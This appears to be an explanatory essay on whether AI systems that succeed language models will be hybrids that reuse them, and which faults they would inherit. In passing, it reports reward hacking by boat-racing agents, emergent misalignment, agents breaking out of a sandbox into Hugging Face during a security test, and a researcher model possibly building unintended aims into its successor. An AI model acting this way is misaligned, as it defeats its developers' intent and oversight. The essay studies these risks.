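# Hybrid successors to language models and what they would inherit

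## What the replacement view and the hybrid view claim

A hybrid successor to a language model is a later, more capable AI system that still uses a pretrained language model, or something derived from one. Language models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and, as of late 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers expect an entirely different kind of AI to replace language models, and conclude that its builders will be able to make it safe from the start. Others expect builders to combine language models with systems for planning and for learning by trial and error. If the second group is right, the successor may inherit some of the language models' faults along with their skills.

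### The working parts

A language model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple connected computing units, that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, and a finished model is essentially a very long list of weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict huge amounts of existing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages need less computing power and turn the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems step by step.

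Reinforcement learning (RL), one of those later stages, is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. The reward can come from people who rate answers, or from a program that checks whether a proof or code works. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation between the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, explains that in a game the reward often arrives only at the end, so the learning method has to work backwards to give each move its share of the credit.

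Search means generating and comparing many candidate moves, plans or proofs before choosing one. A Go program searches with one network that proposes promising moves and another that scores them, so it explores only the best branches of a tree of possible moves too large to explore in full. A world model is a learned model that predicts the likely next state of a situation from its present state and, often, a proposed action. A system with a world model can therefore test a plan by predicting its results before acting.

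An alignment problem arises when a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of rival approaches to AI, describes an early case from OpenAI. Researchers there trained RL agents to steer boats in a racing game with point-earning targets along the course. They wanted the boats to finish the race, but the agents drove in circles, collecting points. These agents learned from points, not text, so misaligned goals predate today's chatbots and do not depend on them.

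### The replacement view, step by step

LeCun is the best-known advocate of replacement. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that develops world models. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Language models will not reach human-level AI.
2. Something else will.
3. That something else will share little with language models.
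4. Its makers can therefore build safety in from the beginning.
5. So the alignment problems of present systems are temporary.

LeCun is blunt about the first step. He told an interviewer in May 2025 that there will be no human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. By April 2026 he was calling the industry's bet on language models "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

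One of his reasons is a calculation in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of that lecture, which compares the amount of data a language model and a young child take in. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of roughly three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying around a byte per second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, more than the model's training data. The calculation compares only volume, but much of what reaches a child's eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and it is hard to know how much to discount for that.

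LeCun's other reason is that he thinks an agent built on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action without being able to predict the consequences, while a planner with a world model predicts them first. Whether language models lack world models is less settled than this contrast suggests. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small model, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed internal activity that represented the board. It also describes a later experiment in which models gave near-flawless driving directions for New York, although their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

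LeCun's candidate for the second and third steps is an architecture that predicts abstract representations instead of words or pixels. His slides urge fellow scientists to abandon generative models, to prefer planning over RL, and not to work on language models if they are interested in human-level AI. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind until 2026, has a more radical version of the third step. His start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating human data.

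The fourth step concerns safety. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log also transcribed, LeCun asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and "not by fine-tuning", as LLMs are. LeCun (2024) had already made the same contrast on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it makes bad outputs less likely without ruling any of them out. LeCun instead wants a planner that searches for actions under built-in safety constraints, which he calls guardrail objectives. AMI Labs includes "controllable and safe" in its short public list of aims.

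His most recent remarks supply something close to the fifth. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks from AI agents, according to a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

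There is some tension here with another of his views. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he considers language models "intrinsically unsafe" and expects the industry to recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027. A leaky sandbox is a fault in the container rather than in the model. Both can be true, since someone can distrust a model and still trust a well-built sandbox. But if language models are intrinsically unsafe, it matters a great deal whether their successor contains one.

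The argument therefore depends heavily on the third step, because steps four and five do not follow from the first two without it. Even with it, they need further support, since a system built from scratch can have its own alignment problems, as the boats did.

### What the hybrid view grants and what it denies

A defender of the hybrid view can accept that language models alone will never reach human-level AI and that some other system will. But the defender expects that system to have much in common with language models. A language model could be part of it without being enough on its own, just as an engine is part of a car.

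Two kinds of AI can share a little or a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* pictures the history of the field as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the architecture of today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. It then considers which common ancestor human-level AI and language models would have. LeCun would say deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic, expects deep learning plus something else. The tree tracks only the descent of ideas, but two systems with distantly related designs can still exchange weights or data, which biological species at that distance mostly cannot do.

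The essay argues against the belief that a new paradigm must be far off. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the next advance arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *T*). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old on this reckoning, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. A rule that extrapolates from a single interval is weak evidence about any date. Still, it shows that "temporary" is not reassuring by itself. If a replacement could arrive within a few years, its builders would have to make an unfamiliar design safe quickly, and if it takes decades, the present problems will last for decades.

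Not everyone who thinks ideas are missing expects a complete break from existing techniques. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found. Otherwise, he says, existing techniques might scale up with some innovation.

Hybrids may inherit a safety benefit from language models as well as their faults. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed by Transformer, argues that models trained on a vast sample of human writing learn a rough average of human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned everything from its own trials would lack this starting point, and Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. If he is right, a successor built without a language model would lose this benefit along with the faults.

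### Five routes of inheritance

Reuse can happen in at least five ways, and a builder who avoids one of them may still depend on another.

The most direct way for a successor to inherit from a language model is to start with copies of its weights. Training has to start from some set of weights, either random ones ("from scratch") or those of an existing model. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LeCun's former group at Meta with LeCun among its authors, describes a system for images, video and text that uses his architecture and starts partly from copied weights. Its predictor began as the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model. Its text encoder began as a Google model, EmbeddingGemma-300M, and the team set the encoder's learning rate to a twentieth of the normal value because this improved performance. A lower learning rate tends to keep weights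 closer to their starting values.

A copied language model brings its dispositions as well as its knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in the pretraining data can make a model more or less misaligned, and that later training does not wipe out the effect. The paper also describes emergent misalignment, in which an otherwise well-behaved model becomes broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data. Further training to make a language model part of a hybrid could therefore bring out faults that were not visible before.

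Builders can instead freeze the language model's weights and put other components around it. Yuan Cao, co-founder of the start-up Unreasonable Labs, argues that a language model with fixed weights cannot produce truly new ideas alone, and wants to "integrate the language model with [a] symbolic procedure", meaning explicit reasoning over structured concepts. Because a frozen model gets no further training, it keeps both its faults and its safeguards. Attackers already know its weaknesses, such as complying with a harmful request once someone rephrases it. However, the model acts on the world only through the components around it, so a builder can place a check there.

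A successor that contains no language model could still learn from one that supplies its reward. Developers already train models partly on feedback from AI instead of human ratings. The successor would inherit the language model's standard for judging answers, including its mistakes. If the language model favours confident answers over correct ones, RL will train the successor to sound confident because that earns more reward, much as it trained the boats to circle. This would happen even though the successor began with random weights and had no such tendency.

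The fourth route is training data written by a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning written by another of its models, R1, reportedly for about $10,000. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. The new model can inherit only what appears in those outputs, so filtering them is a possible defence against unwanted traits, though a filter removes only what its designers thought to look for. The report adds that distillation needs an existing capable teacher model and so cannot directly advance the state of the art.

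Finally, language models might do the research that designs the successor. Marblestone points out that even if scaled-up language models can't learn continually, as people do, they could still lead to systems that can. A model might invent the method, "because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he expects language models to find it hard to step outside the current paradigm, but others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. A successor designed this way need not inherit any of the language model's behaviour, but it could inherit an error in a safety test or a design choice that no person examined. If the model doing the research had aims its makers did not intend, it might also build those aims into the successor.

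"From scratch" is therefore ambiguous. Starting from random weights closes the first route and leaves the other four open. Silver's programme, carried out strictly, would close more, though he could still use a language model to write the code.

### Is it still a language model?

The VL-JEPA system shows why this question may have no yes-or-no answer. Chen and colleagues call it a non-generative vision-language model. It predicts a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a separate decoder turns the numbers into words only when needed. The team also turned off the mask that makes a language model read only from left to right. VL-JEPA is not a language model if the term is defined by training task, but a good part of its weights came from one.

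LeCun no longer counts a system as a pure language model once it adds search. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, and he calls them "no longer pure LLMs". This usage is reasonable, but it makes the first step of the replacement argument easier to accept and less informative, because pure language models could always fall short of human level even if every human-level system contained a language model. For safety, the label matters less than which parts and training signals come from language models and what each of them passes on.

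The two views differ on whether the builders of successor systems will reuse language models by any of the five routes, which faults and safety properties those systems would then inherit, and how much of the resulting system its makers could still design from scratch.

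## Arguments about whether a successor would reuse a language model

The main theoretical reason to expect reuse is that exploration is hard without prior knowledge. A system that learns by trial and error improves by repeating whatever earned reward, so it has to earn some reward before it can improve. On a long task, a system that starts out knowing nothing may never earn any.

### What a pretrained model saves

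A task might have 20 steps with 10 options at each, only one of them right, and give a reward only if all 20 choices are right. A system that chooses at random would succeed, on average, once in 10²⁰ tries, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion tries a second. A pretrained model that picks the right option with probability 0.8 at each step would get the whole sequence right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, which is once in about 87 tries. It would still fail nearly every time, but RL could learn from the successes. Training makes the successful sequence more likely, so the next success comes sooner.

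Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, counts contributions of this kind in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. In the 20-step example, pretraining supplies 60 bits and RL has to add only about six more. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an invented example in which pretraining supplies 322 bits and RL supplies 10. He stresses that the last few bits still matter a great deal in practice. In his example, they raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

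Engineers run into the exploration problem even with pretrained models. RL for language models often has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest. If every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a model with 14 billion weights that practised on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs by the end of the run. A language model is therefore a good enough starting point only if it sometimes succeeds at the task.

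In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use a quantity called coverage to analyze how good the starting model must be. For each possible answer, they divide the probability that the ideal model gives it by the probability that the starting model gives it, and they take the largest ratio. This is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance, which is 87 in the 20-step example. They prove that the running time of any algorithm in their framework must grow at least as fast as this number, up to a cap that depends on how far training lets the model drift from its starting point. The amount of feedback need not grow with it, because a system that explores deliberately can learn from few graded answers, but the system still needs computing time to find answers worth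 grading.

*The Coverage Principle* (Block, 2025) shows that pretraining a model to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds that if the starting model gives the right answer with probability *α*, the number of graded answers that RL needs grows as 1/*α*. If the model does no better than random choice on a problem, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

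Both Foster and colleagues and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse simplified models, in which only the final layer of the network learns. Their theorems also assume a starting model. They show that a good starting model helps a lot, but not that it has to come from text. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents to explore without any reward, using a learned world model. On simple navigation tasks, this gave a better starting point than standard methods of the same kind. Such practice is probably more useful than text for finding a way through a maze, but it is hard to think of a substitute for human writing when the task is to write software or argue a legal case.

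### Rewards along the way

The example depends heavily on the assumption that reward comes only at the end. If a grader checked every step, a system with no pretraining would need at most 10 tries per step, or 200 in all, and the case for reuse would mostly disappear. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version of this. With step-by-step rewards, the amount of training needed grows in proportion to the length of the answer and, at worst, to the number of options at each step. *ExpRL* (2026) provides some support from real language models, since the number of problems that a model could not solve fell fastest when it was rewarded for intermediate steps.

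Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a sharp critic of language models, gives a related answer to the problem of distant rewards. A chess program can learn a value function, which predicts its chance of winning from any position. When the program captures a piece, the prediction rises, and that increase immediately rewards the move. Sutton thinks the same mechanism would work for someone building a company over ten years, because each sign of progress raises the expected outcome.

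But someone or something has to supply the intermediate judgements. A chess program can learn its value function from millions of finished games, but nobody can run millions of companies for ten years each to collect similar data. For open-ended work, a language model is currently the most readily available way to evaluate a half-finished job, and a developer who uses one as a grader is still reusing it.

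### When a good start gets in the way

A small change to the 20-step example makes it an argument against reuse. Suppose the pretrained model has learned from human data to give one of the necessary steps a probability of one in a million, because people almost never take it. The chance of success falls to 0.8¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 70 million. A model that chose at random among the ten options at that step, but was otherwise the same, would succeed about once in 700 tries, or 100,000 times as often.

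The pretrained model is still far better than random guessing, since it needs 70 million tries rather than 10²⁰. It would take four such blocked steps to make it worse. The system can partly fix the problem by ignoring the pretrained model one time in ten and picking at random. It then gets the ordinary steps right a little less often, but succeeds about once in 40,000 tries. This works only because the list of options is short. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 40,000, so a random pick would almost never be right, and the same method would raise the number of tries needed to about 150 million.

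In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that something like this happens to real language models. A model can often predict text well by learning which words tend to go together, without learning the reasoning that produced them. They suspect that this leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that no small change can improve even though much better states exist, and that later RL cannot get it out.

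To test for shallow learning, Han and colleagues gave language models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. The models averaged about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, did much better on some tasks. It copied a short string correctly 95% of the time but sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time.

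These models date from 2024, and by 2026 language models had produced new results in mathematics, so the low scores reflect the limits of one generation of models rather than a permanent limit. The best performer was also a pretrained model that had been given a lot of RL, which is some evidence against the claim that RL cannot fix such a model's weaknesses.

Han and colleagues concede that RL from scratch on natural language is infeasible because the vocabulary is so large. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer symbols, making them gradually harder, and transferring the resulting reasoning skills to language, with factual knowledge kept in a separate memory. Like the defenders of reuse, they think a system needs some preparation before it can learn from rewards in language, but the two sides disagree about whether that preparation should come from internet text.

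### The bitter lesson

Sutton's case against reuse rests mainly on history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that these systems are then outperformed by search and learning, general methods that make better use of growing computing power.

Language models rely on human knowledge, but they acquire it through a general learning method that has scaled extremely well. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He says they turned an enormous amount of computation into ability, but the internet is finite, and the world is much bigger than what people have written about it.

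In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for reuse to Sutton. He suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right, and that learning from experience can take over from there. This is the exploration argument. Sutton rejected it for two reasons.

Sutton's conceptual objection is that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth to check it against. A language model has no goal, and without a goal none of its outputs are right or wrong. This is a serious objection to language models on their own, but it is much weaker once a builder adds a reward, because the reward defines what is right and the model's habits become good or bad guesses about it. In the 20-step example, it makes no difference that the model learned its 0.8 by imitation. Patel pointed out that a model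 trained in this way had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas a system can learn how the physical world works only by acting in it. That distinction is reasonable, but it limits his objection to domains where the rules are unknown.

The other reason is the historical record. Sutton accepts that a builder could in principle start with human knowledge and then switch to methods that scale. But in practice, he said, "it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached to the knowledge they started with. He also told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be friends but have been enemies. This is a serious argument and the stronger of his two, but it is about the long run and researchers' habits. Patel noted that those who want to start from language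 models also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience, so they do not seem especially attached to the starting point.

Patel replied more broadly that imitation and trial and error complement each other. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic can work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps improve a few details, and knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed with the story but called imitation a small layer on top of the basic learning that people share with squirrels. Both descriptions could be true. Squirrels learn a great deal without text, so the exploration argument can't show that all learning needs a language model. But a commercial successor will have to do what language models already do, and most of that work belongs to the layer of imitation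 that squirrels lack.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical counterpart to Patel's view in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They study a task in which a model must say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most of the training data consists of short answers, but a few long ones work through the problem step by step. These useful examples are so rare that a model trained only on prediction needs extreme amounts of data or computing power to learn the task. When RL follows prediction, the model learns to generalise and its answers grow longer, because RL makes it use the step-by-step method it first learned by imitation more often.

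Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his partner in a start-up, told Sequoia Capital that he has no objection to pretraining, only to a model that stops learning once people use it. He would still train a new foundation model (a large general-purpose model) from the beginning rather than fix an existing one, because his algorithms learn how fast each weight should change at the same time as they learn everything else. The new model could not start from copied weights, but it could still learn from human text. Sutton expects builders of intelligent robots to copy an experienced machine and let the copy keep learning, so that they don't have to start over each time. If so, the successors he envisions would inherit what they know from one another rather than from a chatbot.

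### Why Go could do without human games

The most famous example supporting Sutton's argument is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started from random weights and used no human games. After three days of self-play it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same general method to chess and shogi as well as Go and reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours.

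This did not isolate the effect of human data because, as Patel remarked to Sutton, the architecture had also changed. Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent imitated games by top players before training with RL, while the other used RL from the start. The agent that started from scratch did better. In part of the experiment, they also added a penalty that developers often use to keep a language model close to its starting point, which they say restricts exploration further. So pretraining on human data does obstruct later learning, at least in Go, though some of the obstruction may come from how developers use a pretrained model rather than from pretraining itself.

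Go is unusual because it doesn't have the exploration problem. When two hopeless players play each other, one of them still wins, so a system that plays itself gets a useful signal from its first games. Because its opponent improves at the same pace, the task never becomes too hard to learn from. The 20-step example has no equally weak opponent for a beginner to beat, so the beginner just fails.

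The rules of Go are also exact, so a computer can play millions of games in simulation and look many moves ahead without first learning what a move does. Sutton himself says that planning works in Go and in mathematics because people already know the rules for each step. Every game also has a clear winner, so the reward matches exactly what the designers want, and the system can't earn it by flattering a human rater.

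Few kinds of work have all of these features. Mathematics has exact rules, and a proof checker gives a clear verdict, but it has no natural opponent, and a random prover would fail at almost every interesting theorem. Running a company has none of these features. Patel also relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a later DeepMind system in the same family, was a general method for producing specialists, since it was trained separately for each game. Sutton replied that one agent for all games had never been the aim. That may be so, but it is still unclear whether self-play could produce the kind of general competence that language models get from text.

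The history of Go programs also supports reuse. The first program to beat a top human professional had learned from human games, and the program that learned without them came 19 months later.

### Would builders mix the new method with the old?

Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, but something much closer to the human brain will. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He also points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, which no language model would do without grammatical text in its training data.

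He thinks a new kind of AI would take a lot of work to become relevant, and then perhaps only zero to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent. He compares it to AlphaZero, which had to climb slowly to the level of a skilled human and then kept improving. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued mainly that a weaker version of any new method will come before the complete one, in a comment under the essay. Developers will want results early, and nearly every approach to AI allows them to mix imitation with RL, so they will probably combine the weak version with language models. Progress would then look more continuous than Byrnes expects.

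Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He read from a training graph that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best, between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. On the rating scale used for Go and chess, a 1,600-point gap means odds of 10,000 to 1. Greenblatt thinks a single run exaggerates the speed of improvement, because the strongest version needed a larger network and much more training. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which he called "very small, but also" not that small. If computing power is scarce, a builder has good reason to look for a shortcut, and the obvious one is to reuse a language model.

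Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder the new method. A language model learns to produce the responses that people produce in a given context. A thoughtful person, Alice, would instead ask Bob what he meant if she didn't understand him. Byrnes imagines installing a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation comes up, and he expects that she would learn less. He agrees that being able to predict what Bob would say is useful, but he distinguishes this from imitating him.

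Greenblatt did not think this described language models well, because a model that trains on a random collection of computer programs gets better at programming in many new contexts rather than only repeating what it saw. He also thought Byrnes was asking the wrong question, because it doesn't matter much whether the brain's own algorithm can use imitation data directly, as long as builders can find some way to use it.

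I would put Greenblatt ahead here> on the narrow point.

Byrnes's thought experiment covers only the use of a language model as a source of reflexes inside the new system. It gives no reason why the new system could not consult a language model, train on selected parts of its output or take rewards from it.

The two also disagreed about whether a half-finished version would be worth combining with anything. Another commenter argued that evolution finds improvements one at a time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, builders might find a few, add them to existing systems and profit from them long before finding the rest. Someone else objected that copying differs from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may get nothing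 from it until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes doubts that adding parts of the brain's design to a language model would be useful. He thinks the cortex is the essential part, and that AI researchers already know about the other useful components, such as learning from prediction errors, and use them where they help. His argument assumes that parts of the cortex's method would be of little use without the rest. Neither side has much evidence on this, because nobody knows how the cortex works.

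### Early successors and dangerous ones

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bases his argument for continuity on the incentives of AI companies. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the leading companies have little reason to risk trying something else. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months testing ideas they already have, and progress will resume with whichever one works. A new paradigm would then most likely begin "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". It would also develop quickly, because the companies already own the computing power that early language models lacked at first.

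Alexander's argument is about how capable the new systems would be, and it does not by itself establish what they would contain. A company could match its old model with a completely new one, as DeepMind did in Go. The argument supports reuse only with the added assumption that including a language model is the cheapest way to start from a language model's level. That seems likely if the new method is expensive to train. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, a small group could skip the hybrid stage, since it would need neither investors nor an early product.

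It therefore helps to separate two claims, the first of which is that early successors to language models will be hybrids. The exploration argument supports this claim for work that involves language and offers few intermediate rewards, and commercial incentives support it too. Even Byrnes has little reason to deny it. He told Greenblatt that a mixed system that does no better than a language model does not count against his prediction, which concerns only what happens after the new method begins to do things that language models cannot.

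The other claim, that the dangerous successors will be hybrids, needs more support. Human data helped to produce AlphaGo, the first champion-level Go program, but the strongest program was trained without it. If AI becomes dangerous at about the level where it first overtakes people, the system to worry about would be a hybrid like AlphaGo. If the serious danger comes only with a later design that doesn't rely on human data, safety research on hybrids could be focused on the wrong kind of system.

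Greenblatt has a partial answer, which draws on Byrnes's comparison of language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs. Those programs played well but not as well as the best humans. Greenblatt observed that, on this comparison, language models would take over a substantial share of human work before the new method overtook the best people. A purer successor would then arrive in a world already changed by language models and hybrids, which might well have done much of the research behind it. Byrnes expects them to be no more than helpful tools in that research, like a programming library or a search engine.

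## What existing systems with search, world models and reinforcement learning keep

Developers have already combined language models with search, reinforcement learning and world models, and a few have tried to leave out the language model. Each system's design shows which of the five routes it uses.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are the simplest case. Their builders start with all the weights of a finished language model, then let it write long chains of reasoning and reward it for correct answers.

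AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models without changing their weights. The models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to develop further. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, needed 49. Without Gemini, the search would have to change the code at random, and almost all random changes would break the program.

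### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is closer to what people usually mean by a hybrid, because it combines a pretrained network with AlphaZero-style RL and search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built it. The system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. At each point it receives a text listing the known facts and remaining goals, and it replies with a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. Lean then runs the tactic and returns either a new list or an error.

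The network that proposes tactics has 3 billion weights and began as a language model. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from proofs people wrote for Mathlib, Lean's main library. This taught it to write valid tactics and to estimate how many steps a proof still needs.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the system tried to prove or disprove millions of statements, and the network trained on the successful attempts. Each tactic subtracted one point from a proof's score, so short proofs scored better. When a tactic split a goal into parts, only the longest branch counted, which encouraged splits into parts of similar difficulty. For example, a proof whose first tactic split the goal into branches of three and five steps scored −6 rather than −9. A tenth of the network's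 training examples in this stage still came from Mathlib, so it was still partly imitating people.

The search builds a tree of partial proofs. Leaving aside one adjustment to the probabilities, it chooses at each point the tactic with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *π* · √*N* / (*n* + 1)

*Q* is higher when the proof seems to need fewer steps after that tactic, and *π* is the probability the network assigns to that tactic. *N* counts the visits to this point in the tree, *n* counts how often the search has tried the tactic there, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. An untried tactic with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.01. A tactic that the network never proposes is not in the tree, so search can correct the network's ranking of the tactics it proposes but can't add new ones. RL can change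 which tactics the network proposes.

AlphaProof also relies on a second, much larger language model. Unlike Go, where every game starts from the same empty board, mathematics requires many different problems to learn from, and people had written few of them in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. They kept many versions of each problem, which gave them some 80 million Lean statements. The translation took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 that the main RL stage needed. People had translated only about 3,500 of the training problems by hand, so without Gemini, AlphaProof would have had very little to practise on.

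Gemini correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems at the first attempt. These errors did little harm in training, because the system can still practise on a mistranslated problem, and Lean checks the proof either way. A builder can evidently use a language model's data without passing on all its mistakes, as long as something other than a language model checks the results.

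Gemini helped AlphaProof again at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong guesses for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest in the competition. To find each full proof, it then trained for two or three days on variants of the problem, most of them written by Gemini. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

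AlphaProof inherits from language models through copied weights, data and a frozen model that makes guesses, but its reward comes from Lean. Its inheritance is also narrower than what a chatbot would pass on. Nobody trained the proof network to be an assistant, and it writes only tactics, so it has little opportunity to flatter or mislead anyone.

### SIMA 2 and Genie 3

SIMA 2, another Google DeepMind system, inherits far more. It plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, and trained it on recordings of people playing (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. SIMA 2 still produces text, which a simple program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

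Recordings of gameplay do not include the player's thoughts, so a larger Gemini model wrote matching reasoning and dialogue for a small number of recordings. SIMA 2 learned from these examples as well as the plain recordings, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success.

In the last stage, the agent practised in games it had not met before, and Gemini models took over most of the teaching. One Gemini model set tasks, another watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. The team also tried using a separate Gemini Pro model to plan and give SIMA 2 instructions. Altogether, Gemini supplied the starting weights, part of the training data, the later rewards and an optional planner.

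Genie 3 is the world model in this project. It generates a scene from a text description or a picture, and the scene responds in real time as someone moves through it. The team used Genie 3 only after SIMA 2 had learned to play, first to test the finished agent and then to run a preliminary round of self-improvement. After the agent practised in generated city scenes, its scores rose on nearly every task there, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Google DeepMind's blog post announcing Genie 3 does not make clear which part of the model processes the text descriptions.

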